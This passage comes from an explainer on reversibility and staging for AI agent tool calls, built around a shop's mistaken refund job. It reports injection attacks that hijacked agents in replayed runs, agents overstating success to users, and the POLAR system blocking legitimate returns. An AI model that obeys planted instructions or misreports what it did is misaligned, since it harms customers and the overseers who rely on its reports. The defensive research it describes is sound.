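The shop's agent could have met the first half, which is the classical rule, in a fraction of a second by saving the database results and the model's replies. To meet the second half, the shop could have compared the list with the payment company's record of money received. The 60 test charges had moved no money, so this comparison would have revealed them before the agent sent any refunds.

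A check can miss an error, so how long to hold an output still depends on how late its errors tend to surface. According to Chen and colleagues, an early check can block an effect before it does damage, while a later one covers more of what the agent did but may come too late to prevent it.

Since some errors will get through, the shop should keep the checkpoint from before the decision even after it sends the refunds. *Always-On Agents* also recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it. Once the engineer recognizes the test charges, the shop can follow these links from their records to the 60 refunds and 60 emails that depended on them.

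## Sorting actions by whether they can be taken back

Checking and holding both take too long for the shop to do them for every tool call. A database query needs no hold, and a file edit may need only a saved copy. Before the agent starts work, the shop has to know which calls it could undo afterwards.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a study from November, sort calls into five classes by what recovery would take:

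| Class | How to recover | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to recover, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Put back exactly what was there before | Act, then report it |
| R2, compensable | Take a known further action that leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Rely on a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
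| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorization |

R4 requires somebody to authorize an action but doesn't forbid it, since the shop does want its customers to receive emails. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) similarly requires explicit permission in a company's policy for any action that the company can't compensate for.

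Only R1 means exact restoration, and it has three requirements:

- **A full record.** The earlier state exists in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
- **Authority.** Whoever made the call can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- **No outside observer.** Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may contain the whole earlier state, but the agent still needs permission to write that state back. Restoring a page also doesn't undo the effect on people who have already read the changed version.

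R2 allows a small difference that the owner accepts. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted it. SQLite kept an empty internal table that had not been there before, a difference hardly anyone would mind.

The classes don't measure how much harm a call can do. A wrong refund of 5 euros and one of 50,000 euros belong to the same class, so the shop still needs separate limits on amounts.

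Two classification schemes rank emails and payments in opposite order. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use four classes and count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, but a settled payment as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later, while a payment may be recoverable with the recipient's help. Zhai and colleagues study what an agent can still do when a user changes the instructions halfway through, and sending a correction is one option. R4 is the better label for deciding whether to release an email, because a correction can't undo the recipient's reading of the original.

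### Classing an agent's tools

Following Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a team can class its agent's tools like this:

1. List every tool the agent can call, including general ones such as a command line, and note which account each one uses.
2. For each tool, write down everything that a successful call can change. If it can't change anything, the tool is R0.
3. Check each change against the three requirements. If it meets all of them, it is R1.
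4. If it doesn't, look for a compensating action. The change is R2 if the agent can take that action itself at a known cost. It is R3 if recovery needs a person or an outside process, or if the change affects access, passwords or the availability of a service. It is R4 if it delivers content to outsiders or destroys something that has no copy.
5. Give the tool the highest class among its effects.
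6. Add rules that lower the class for particular arguments, the values that the agent passes to the tool. A call that matches no rule keeps the tool's class, and a tool that isn't on the list is R4.
7. Try out every undo that an R1 or R2 label relies on.

Step 6 matters because one tool can do very different things. A file-editing tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested can preview a change without making it, and only the preview is R0. A lowering rule should describe a narrow form of call that the team knows to be safe, not just any call without an obviously dangerous word. For example, a database request that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can still run a function that writes. Options are also easy to overlook. An AI assistant helping with the study rated a browser's search tool R0, missing an option that saves the results to a file.

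An action's class depends on the account because of the authority requirement. Suppose an agent deletes an internal record that an administrator can restore from a recycle bin but the agent cannot. The deletion is R1 for the administrator and R3 for the agent.

A team can also lower an action's class by first saving the state it will change. Waghmare and Sufi let a deployment treat a private file edit as R1 if the deployment declares what it will save, how it will restore the saved copy and how long it will keep that copy. The system must confirm the copy before the call goes ahead. If saving fails, the call returns to its original class. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

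### The refund job

By these rules, the five steps of the shop's job fall into three classes:

| Step | Class | Reason | When the class would be lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order database | R0 | The query changes nothing | |
| Refund 200 customers | R3 | Getting the money back depends on each customer | While the agent can still cancel the refund |
| Email them | R4 | The customers read the message | While the email is a draft |
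| Deploy the checkout fix | R3 | The new code can turn customers away | On a test server that no customer uses |
| Post a public notice | R4 | Strangers read and copy it | While the notice is a draft |

A refund is harder to reverse than a charge, because the shop can undo a mistaken charge by itself but needs the customer's help to recover a mistaken refund.

The deployment shows why a team has to classify effects, not just files. The code alone would be R1, but the orders that the new checkout rejected cannot be restored.

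The drafts in the last column are R1, so staging lowers an R4 action to R1 until its release.

### Labels that come with the tools

Classifying every tool by hand is slow, but many tools already come with labels. The Model Context Protocol, a standard many agents use to reach their tools, lets a tool's supplier attach four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own account, explains that software should assume the worst about a tool without hints and distrust hints from an untrusted supplier, because a tool marked as read-only can still delete files.

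Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 195 working servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and found no hints on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a census of 98,291 tools, many from one publisher. The destructive hint appeared on 65.8% of them, but it means nothing on a tool marked as read-only, and only 12.9% of all the tools had a destructive hint that applied.

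Even complete hints leave out what the classes need. They don't say whether an undo exists, who may use it or what it costs. Waghmare and Sufi compared hints with their own registry, a list of draft classes for 536 tools on 20 servers. They converted the hints into classes as follows:

- A read-only tool becomes R0.
- Any other tool that deals with the outside world becomes R4.
- A tool that stays inside becomes R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it isn't.

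No combination of hints gives R2. Of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, the hints put 85 in a higher class than the registry did and 33 in a lower one, so 118 differed in all. If the shop required approval for R2 and above and relied on hints, 20 tools would run without the approval that their registry class requires. Ten of these are marked read-only by their suppliers but listed as irreversible in the registry.

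The registry may be wrong, however. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries with the help of an AI and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft class, 67 put the tool in a higher class and only six put it in a lower one. Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches that the AI had proposed, so the review doesn't measure the registry's accuracy.

The disagreements are concentrated in the middle classes. The review confirmed 58 of the 68 tools drafted as R0 or R4, but only 17 of the 80 R1, R2 and R3 drafts it rated. It left only one of the 31 tools drafted as R1 in that class. People seem to agree fairly well on whether a call does nothing or can never be undone. They agree much less on whether an undo will work, partly because they make different assumptions about who is watching and who may carry out the repair. A team could start from someone else's R0 and R4 labels, but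 it should test the middle ones on its own systems.

### Testing the undo

Waghmare and Sufi ran such tests themselves. In the simplest, an agent edited a text file, and in some versions a colleague edited it afterwards. They compared three ways of removing the agent's edit:

- **Restoring the saved copy** brought back the original file, but it erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where there was any.
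- **Restoring only an unchanged file** kept the colleague's work, but it left the agent's edit in place too.
- **Merging**, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file for a person to sort out.

The registry had classed saving a commit (a recorded set of changes) in Git, the version-control program, as R1 because Git can step back by one commit. Stepping back worked for ordinary commits but failed in two cases. If a colleague had since added another commit, it removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

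In SQLite, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the row. A test that only checked whether the database matched its original state would have counted this as a perfect recovery. An undo therefore has to remove the mistake and keep any legitimate work done since.

In one SQLite test, by contrast, an action was easier to reverse than its class implied. The registry classes a general write command as R4 because the change is permanent by the time the command returns. But the testers could restore the old values if they had saved them first and nobody had changed the same row in the meantime.

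Whether an action can be taken back can also depend on software that the agent's owner doesn't control. When testers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not. All three lost text from a richer editor.

These were small tests on local data, chosen to probe particular claims. They don't show how often an undo fails in general, and nobody edited anything while a recovery was running. But they show that an action's class can change after the call. If another developer improves the shop's checkout an hour after the agent's deployment, restoring the old version also removes that improvement.

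### Why a small share of calls matters

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8% of about a million tool calls were irreversible, which suggests that R4 calls are rare in practice. But Claude saw each call on its own, and a request to delete a file doesn't show whether a backup exists. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated. A sample of calls also gives extra weight to agents that make long series of small file edits.

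In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, by contrast, 115 of the 536 tools (21%) are R4. This doesn't conflict with the earlier figure, which counts calls rather than tools, because an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends. Zhai and colleagues' reversibility ratio is also based on tools. It is the share of a task's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo, so an agent with 19 reading tools and one email tool scores 0.95 even if it sends 200 emails.

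A small share of calls can still cause most of the harm. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, eight of them irreversible, and each call has a 1% chance of being wrong. A reversible mistake costs 1 euro to put right, and an irreversible one costs 500 euros. The expected losses are:

- Reversible calls: 992 × 0.01 × 1 = 9.92 euros
- Irreversible calls: 8 × 0.01 × 500 = 40 euros

The eight calls account for 80% of the expected loss. They would account for more than half if an irreversible mistake caused more than 124 times the loss of a reversible one. Holding only those eight would let the other 992 run without delay.

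An average also hides jobs like the shop's. If the agent sends each refund and each email with a separate call, 201 of the job's 403 calls are R4. The errors in these calls aren't independent, since one wrong list produced all 60 wrong emails. The shop would do better to check the list once than to approve 200 emails one by one.

The 0.8% may also be out of date. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found that tools for taking action, rather than reading or reasoning, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, measured by downloads. But downloads don't show whether anyone called the tools, and many actions, such as file edits, are easy to reverse.

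### Looking for an undo at run time

A class assigned to an action in advance may no longer be right when the agent makes the call. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for an undo just before each call that would change something. The system still relies on a handwritten table but checks it against the current state of the database.

The table describes each tool by one or more of five relations, and each relation has a score:

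| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w, the author's confidence in the entry, up to 1 |
| The tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use voucher | 0 |
| It reaches outside the system, for example by email | 0 |

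POLAR works backwards from the proposed calls and assembles a sequence π of undo steps. The sequence scores only as much as its weakest step u:

φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in π

POLAR refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. An undo with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10% scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so it passes. POLAR doesn't run the undo first, so a high score doesn't prove the undo will work.

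Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. With POLAR, the agents completed more tasks correctly in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on the shop tasks often fell, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had mostly blocked returns and exchanges there, which can be what a customer wants.

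Even the airline improvement may not have come from the search. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact reversals, which no airline tool has, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Nobody checked whether the 1,745 calls that POLAR blocked would have done harm.

POLAR would refuse all 200 of the shop's apology emails, although 140 of the customers should get one. A low score justifies staging a call and checking it, but not refusing it. POLAR has a setting that asks the user to confirm instead, but Kang and colleagues report no comparison for it because their records of that experiment conflict.

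## Finding side effects in calls that are supposed only to read

The shop lets its agent query the order database without a hold because the query changes nothing. The runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, often runs all reads this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a runtime may approve tools marked as read-only without asking the user. Holding reads would also be impractical, because the agent usually needs the result before it can choose its next step.

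Staging, checks and holds apply only to calls that the runtime recognises as having effects. If a supposed read deletes a record or sends a customer's name to another company, the effect happens immediately and unchecked. The damage is also hard to repair later, because the log lists the call as a read, so an engineer looking for effects to undo will pass over it.

### How a read can change something

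Such effects arise in at least eight ways, shown here with invented examples from the shop:

| Mechanism | What the agent does | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure through a web address or search query | Searches the web for a customer's name and complaint | The search company receives both |
| Read receipt | Opens a customer's message | The customer learns that someone has read it, and staff no longer see it as new |
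| Link that acts when opened | Follows a link in a supplier's email to see where it leads | The link cancels an order |
| One-time link | Opens a password-reset link to check that it works | The customer can no longer use it |
| Database function | Runs `SELECT nextval('invoice_number')` | The database uses up an invoice number |
| Output-file option | Searches a document and names a file for the results | The tool overwrites an existing file |
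| Lock | Opens an order in editing mode | Colleagues can't change the order until the lock ends |
| Charge or quota | Looks up a company in a paid register | The shop pays for the lookup |

Most of these do limited damage. A lock ends, and the shop can send a new password link. PostgreSQL doesn't reuse the invoice number, even after a rollback, but a gap in the numbering may not matter.

Disclosure is the most serious side effect because it can't be undone. It is also easy to overlook, since a web address can contain data as well as a destination. If the agent opens a map with a customer's home address in the link, the map company receives that address. A server receives whatever the link contains even if the requested page doesn't exist.

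Small side effects can add up when software reads faster than a person would. Bowman (2011) discussed a *New York Times* account that allowed 20 articles a month and counted every article request toward that limit. An agent checking links to 20 articles would use up the month's allowance in seconds.

### What counts as safe on the web

Web software has faced this problem for decades. A browser normally fetches a page with a GET request and submits a form with a POST request. HTTP, the standard for these requests, classes GET as a safe method. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes the definition, which says a method is safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only". This means the client does not request or expect any change on the server, and reasonable use should not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden. The current standard, from 2022, keeps this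 definition.

HTTP's definition of a safe method covers what the client asks for, not everything the server does. The standard allows side effects, such as adding each request to a log, which could eventually fill the disk, or charging an advertiser when someone clicks on an advertisement. The client did not request these effects and is not accountable for them. Roy Fielding, who co-wrote the standard, explained in 2002 that HTTP requires the semantics of a GET to be safe, not its results. If a GET does harm, he said, whoever built the website is at fault.

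That rule determines who is to blame, but the shop needs to know whether anything has reached the outside world. An agent can disclose a customer's address even in a proper GET request.

In May 2005, Google released its Web Accelerator, which fetched the pages behind links before the user clicked, so that they would open faster. It relied on websites to follow the rule. On 6 May, Jason Fried reported in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) that users of Backpack, his company's web application, had found their pages "disappearing". Backpack had ordinary links for deleting things, and the accelerator was following them.

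The usual protections, confirmation prompts and passwords, didn't help. Backpack asked "Are you sure you want to delete this?", but that question was a script in the page, and the accelerator requested the link's address without running it. The accelerator also worked in the browser of a user who had already signed in, so passwords didn't stop it. Fried's readers described other problems. One had lost sales leads from a company database, and another couldn't use webmail because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link. A third had built systems in which opening a record locked it for everyone else, and feared that the first user to sign in would lock every record.

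Not everyone could reproduce the fault. One reader found that the accelerator fetched only pages marked for it, and another found that it deleted nothing on a test page with delete links. A third suspected that Google was showing some users pages it had stored for others. So prefetching may not explain every loss, although Fried's team traced Backpack's losses to prefetching and added code to block it. The accelerator later returned, and Bicking wrote in *Google at it again* that it still followed links such as "delete this" and "logout".

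Developers disagreed about whose fault this was. The standard at the time said that a GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. David Heinemeier Hansson, who argued Backpack's side, replied that "should not" allows exceptions for good reason, and that many developers had considered a login page reason enough. Others answered that a site with such links was broken. W3C, the web's standards body, had warned a year earlier, in a slide titled *HTTP GET used for unsafe interactions (not good)*, that a search engine or prefetching program could trigger an "Add to Cart" link.

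An agent that browses with a user's account is in much the same position as the accelerator. It can at least read a link's text and avoid one marked "delete this", but the text doesn't always show what the link does.

The request type can also make a read look like a write. Many services accept long queries by POST, which is not a safe method, so a runtime that holds every POST will also hold many harmless reads. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, 2026) describes a new request type that carries a long query in the body, as POST does, but marks it as a read.

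### What a runtime can learn from tool labels

HTTP has one official list of safe methods. In MCP, each supplier labels its own tools, marking reads with a hint called readOnlyHint. A runtime should assume the worst when hints are missing, so an omission causes at most an unnecessary approval, but a false "read-only" label lets a call with side effects run without approval.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* reports a July 2026 census of how suppliers use the hints. The census requested tool lists from 9,234 remote servers, and 4,838 returned a total of 98,291 tools. The most common combination of hints, on 39.9% of tools, was read-only, non-destructive, harmless to repeat and open to the outside world. Most of these tools came from a single publisher, which supplied 45.0% of all the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the combination's share falls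 to 7.3%, and the most common pattern is no hints, on 47.2% of tools.

Labels are even rarer in other samples. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* found no hints on 58.8% of tools from locally run servers. Labelling was all or nothing, with 72 servers labelling every tool and 122 labelling none, so whether a tool has a label seems to depend more on its publisher's habits than on what the tool does. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found hints on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%) from 100 GitHub projects.

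A tool can also be correctly labeled read-only and still disclose data. A web search is read-only because it changes nothing in its environment, but it is also open-world because the query goes to another company. A runtime that checks only the read-only hint will approve the disclosure along with the search. The open-world hint warns of outside contact, but it doesn't distinguish a tool that only receives outside data from one that can send the shop's data out. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, count five separate proposals for new labels. One draft would add labels for trust and for data sensitivity.

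### Descriptions that don't match the code

An agent chooses tools mainly by their written descriptions and normally can't see their code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, a program collected the main function, the helper functions it calls and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. The program then queried a language model twice, once on whether the description matched the code and once on whether it didn't. If the answers conflicted, a further query decided between them.

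Of 19,200 tools, 1,907 (9.93%) had a description that didn't match the code, and 35.00% of the servers had at least one such tool. The commonest fault was a description that promised more than the code could do. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of the mismatches, or roughly 470 tools. Several of the published examples look like harmless reads or conversions:

- A tool for converting a "local" PDF file uploads the file to an outside service.
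- A tool for running SQL queries "safely" runs any command it receives and makes the changes permanent.
- A tool that is supposed only to repeat a message adds a secret key to its reply.
- A tool that returns the text of a document also writes a file to disk.

The true number of mismatches is probably somewhat higher. Shi, Zhang and colleagues checked by hand 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools had no mismatch, and five of the passed tools had one. If the same share of all 15,123 passed tools have a mismatch, the program missed about 380. The study doesn't measure how often the read-only hint is wrong, because it compared the code with descriptions, not with hints.

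About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so a team that finds one misleading description should look closely at everything else from the same server.

### Treating web reads as possible disclosures

A runtime can guard against disclosure without knowing what each tool's code does. It can track whether the agent has read any data and, once it has, ask for approval before any call that could send data out. Waghmare and Sufi call this a session guard. It exempts destinations on an approved list, which they left empty in their test.

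Waghmare and Sufi applied several policies to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often each policy would have required approval. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in the data the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47. The other 1,209 runs contained no attack.

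| Policy | Attack actions needing approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Session guard, with web visits as possible disclosures | 29 | 1,904 |
| Ask before every web visit as well | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard covered 11 more attack actions than asking before every write, and made nine more approval requests. It covered those 11 only because it treated a web visit as a possible disclosure. That rule added 13 requests compared with the same guard without it, which is still a very small number.

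Asking before every web visit added only 20 requests to the 1,891, so the runs without an attack can't have contained many visits. Many of those runs simulated customer service. An agent that uses the web a lot would probably add more requests. A research agent that reads a private file and then opens 100 web pages would need 100 approvals, unless its owner had approved the sites in advance. People who face that many requests may stop reading them.

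The replay also does not show how many attacks the guard would have prevented, because it counts only the points at which a policy would have required approval, and nobody was there to refuse it. The 29 actions include only those that Waghmare and Sufi could trace. But the 11 extra cases show that a rule based on reads and writes can miss a whole route of attack.

### Testing a tool before trusting it as a read

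A team can look for hidden effects by running the tool on a disposable system and checking what changed:

1. **List every option.** Look especially for arguments that name a file, a web address or a recipient.
2. **Isolate the tool.** Run it on copies of the files and database, with invented customers. Give one customer a name that occurs nowhere else, so that it is easy to find in the network traffic.
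3. **Record the state.** Include files and their permissions, database rows and counters, unread marks, locks and any remaining quota.
4. **Run the tool.** Try every option and some invalid input, and repeat each call. A second call can reveal a used-up link, and a second account can reveal a lock.
5. **Compare the state.** Look for differences in everything recorded in step 3.
6. **Inspect the network traffic.** Log where each request goes and what it contains, then search for the invented name. This step would expose the "local" PDF converter.
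7. **Limit the tool in real use.** Give it an account that can only read, and block destinations it doesn't need.
8. **Treat everything else as writing.** This applies to unknown tools, new versions and any option that the team hasn't tested.

Waghmare and Sufi ran this kind of comparison on a few reading tools. A Git command that displays changes and an SQLite query changed nothing they measured. In another check, three PostgreSQL queries left the test rows unchanged. But comparing only the rows would not reveal a used-up invoice number, because the database keeps that counter separately. The team can therefore find only effects that show up in what it records in step 3.

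Read-only credentials can stop a write that the test missed, but they don't prevent disclosure. A tool with only read permission can still copy a customer's name into a web address. Some databases also let a function run with its owner's permissions, so the team has to restrict which functions the account can call.

Isolation works only if the team can run the tool itself. In August 2026, 49.7% of the servers in the MCP registry ran only on their suppliers' machines, where users can't inspect the files or the outgoing traffic. The shop can compare its own account before and after a call to such a server, but it can't see what the supplier keeps or passes on. Every call also sends its arguments to the supplier, so if they contain customer data, the shop should treat even a lookup as a disclosure.

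## Staging effects while the agent keeps working

Once the shop knows which calls have outside effects, it can stage those effects and let the agent keep working. Xsyncfs and Remus similarly buffered the output of ordinary programs. An agent's output is harder to buffer because the agent reads the reply to each tool call before choosing the next one. While a refund waits in a table, the runtime still has to give the agent a reply, and a misleading one can lead the agent to tell a customer that the money has been sent.

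### Acting first and undoing afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier argued in *GoEX* that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that is about to perform it. Their runtime, also called GoEX, therefore avoids the wait by carrying out an agent's action at once and letting the user keep or undo the result.

To undo a call to an outside service, GoEX looks up the reverse call in a table that developers can fill in beforehand. If the table has no entry, a language model proposes a reverse call. GoEX then records whether the proposed call worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once" about each kind of call.

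For actions that can't be reversed, GoEX limits the possible damage by withholding credentials. A request that mentions Slack gives the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank. This would have done little to protect the shop, because its agent needed the payment account to do its job and all 60 wrong refunds were within its permissions.

GoEX has two ways to undo database changes. It can have a model write a reverse operation and test it on a tiny invented database, or it can leave the transaction open until the user approves the changes. Leaving the transaction open guarantees a clean undo, but other users may have to wait for it to close. It is also a form of staging, since nothing becomes permanent before the user agrees. Patil and colleagues describe the design but do not measure how often the undo works.

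### Ways to stage an effect

The right technique depends on what the agent wants to change:

| Technique | Typical use | Reply to the agent | What later steps read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbox | Emails, refunds, posts | "Queued, not sent" | The old state at the outside service |
| Shadow copy | Files and databases | The real result, from the copy | The changed copy |
| Dry run or quote | Deployments, purchases | What the call would do or cost | The old state |
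| Provisional booking | Stock, seats, appointments | A confirmation with an expiry time | The booking, until it expires |

An outbox is a table of messages and requests that the system has recorded but not sent. Cordon's outbox stores each one's destination and content, the earlier results it came from, and whether the agent has authority to send it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which a held call returns "pending" and ends as approved, rejected or expired. Under this mechanism, an approval releases only the exact request that the reviewer saw, so the agent can't change it after the review.

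The runtime can't wait until then to respond, because many chat interfaces expect a response to every tool call before the conversation continues. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a workaround for slow tools, which also suits staged effects. The runtime returns an interim response at once and adds a separate message with the outcome later. Both carry a job number so that the agent can match them.

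The staging system's reply to the agent also has to be true. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses the term "false return" for a call that reports success without having done what the agent asked. A staging system that replies "refund successful" while the refund is still held produces a false return every time. A reply can also wrongly report failure. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a command that the runtime reported as timed out after three seconds, although it kept running and finished its side effect. An agent that trusts such a report may retry the command and duplicate the side effect.

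Even after receiving an accurate reply, the agent may overstate what has happened. *HINTBench* (2026) has an error category for this and gives the example of an agent that tells the user it has submitted an order when the order is still a draft. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, includes a case where a customer has repaid a loan but another department still has to release the bank's claim on the collateral. In one attempt, the agent told the customer that the claim was "being released", and in another that it "has been released". A reviewer approved both messages, and both went out.

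The outside service has no record of effects still in the outbox. If the shop's agent looks up an order's refunds in Stripe while one is waiting in the outbox, Stripe will return none, and the agent may stage a second one. The shop should therefore have its lookup tool add any refunds still in the outbox to Stripe's results.

A shadow copy lets the agent make real changes to a private version of the files or data. Copying everything first would be slow, so most systems use copy-on-write, which duplicates a file only when the agent first changes it. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) contrasts this with the Git worktrees used by many coding agents, which duplicate every file. BranchFS, the file system in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), creates a copy in under 350 microseconds and merges small changes back in under a millisecond.

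Some databases offer the same thing through branches. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as an isolated, changeable version that shares as much unchanged data with its parent as possible. In an example from *Zeta-Lite* (2026), an agent adds a row on a branch, and the row reaches the main database only when the agent merges the branch. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database provider, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

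With a shadow copy, the agent gets a real result, and its later steps read the copy. The shop's agent could edit the checkout code, test it and correct it while customers use the old code. Deploying the new code to the live servers would be a separate effect that goes in the outbox.

The copy has to include everything the work depends on. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Python program connected to a database. If the system copies only the database, the program keeps outdated information about it in memory. If the system copies only the program, the program's experimental changes go into the real database.

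A change can also set off others that the agent never requested. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a database trigger (a rule that runs automatically) adds a notification. Every component reports success. If another program emails whatever appears in the notification table, merging the branch will send an email that never passed through the outbox. The shop has to compare the whole branch with the original to find such additions, because the agent's list of changes won't include them.

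A dry run shows what a call would do without carrying it out. AWS and Kubernetes already offer this for some calls, and Patil and colleagues proposed that other services do the same, so that users could preview a change before approving it. But since a dry run changes nothing, the agent's next step still reads the old state, which makes it hard to preview a job whose second step depends on the first. *Gecko* (2026) addresses this by simulating the tools. A language model tracks the simulated state and updates it after each call, so later simulated calls reflect earlier ones. The simulation may be wrong, and even a correct preview can be out of date by the time the real call runs.

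A quote is firmer than a dry run because the seller guarantees the price until a stated time. A provisional booking also reserves the goods. The *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a design for purchases by agents, combines the two:

1. The buyer's agent asks for a price. The seller's system reserves the stock, appointment or seat and returns a reference number and an expiry time.
2. The agent authorizes the payment before the offer expires. If it doesn't, the reservation lapses.
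3. The seller's system confirms the order, for example by issuing the ticket. If it can't, it voids the payment.

Reserving an item has an immediate outside effect, because nobody else can buy it in the meantime. It is safe because the seller has agreed in advance that the reservation can be cancelled.

The agent receives a real confirmation, but later steps can rely on it only for a limited time. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) expresses this for a hotel booking b with expiry time d. In slightly simplified form, where t is the current time, a recorded confirmation means:

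Issued(b, d) ∧ (t < d ⇒ Held(b))

The hotel's service issued a confirmation that the hotel will hold the room until time d. After d, the record still proves that the service issued the confirmation, but not that the hotel is holding the room. If the rest of a job has to wait five hours and the hotel holds the room for only one hour, the agent has to renew the booking or check it again before release.

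### The refund job in Cordon

Cordon, the prototype by Chen and colleagues, combines an outbox with a shadow copy and treats the agent's whole task as one transaction. It intercepts each tool call just before it runs. The shop's refund job would pass through three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent reads the order database and draws up its list. Cordon records that the list came from that query. The 200 refunds, the 200 emails and the public notice go into the outbox, each linked to the list. The edited checkout code goes into the shadow copy, and the request to deploy it goes into the outbox.
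2. **Validate.** Cordon examines the staged changes together with their links, the agent's authority and the shop's policy.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the job passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the outbox entries. If it fails, Cordon discards the file changes and cancels the entries.

The links matter because steps that look harmless alone can be harmful together. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Each step is routine, but Cordon can trace the message back to the key even if the key no longer appears in the text.

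The wrong refund list would break none of Cordon's general rules, which mostly concern secrets, untrusted input and authority. The shop would have to add its own rule, such as one that compares the refunds with the payment company's records. With staging, the shop can apply that rule to all 200 refunds together before any are sent.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a risky effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent caused the effect in every workflow, but Cordon stopped all 45 effects before release. For comparison, they built adapters that imitated nine kinds of existing defence, including prompt filters and sandboxes. These stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards.

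That comparison somewhat overstates Cordon's advantage. Each adapter was tested on only its own five workflows, so the 14 is a total for nine separate defences, which might have done better together. Chen and colleagues also designed the risks and the policy that Cordon enforced. The perfect score is good evidence that Cordon can stop violations its rules describe, but the test did not include an ordinary mistake like the shop's.

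With every approval granted, Cordon modestly increased the mean task time, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. In a separate test of undoing failed steps, Cordon discarded the staged changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume in all 15 trials. Git's restore command left a median of 73 unwanted differences, and the agent could not resume in any trial. On two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

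### The refund job in Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that runs reversible actions immediately and stages only the rest. When its example agent books a holiday, the flight, hotel and car reservations go out at once and return real confirmations. Atomix holds the confirmation email and sends the agent a reply that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations, which may cost a fee, and deletes the email.

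The shop's classification therefore decides what Atomix does with a refund. If the shop calls refunds reversible at a cost, Atomix will send all 200 immediately and try to recover the money if something goes wrong. The shop has to class them as irreversible to have them held. The job then goes through four stages:

1. **Execute.** The agent makes its calls. Atomix records what each one read and holds the refunds and emails.
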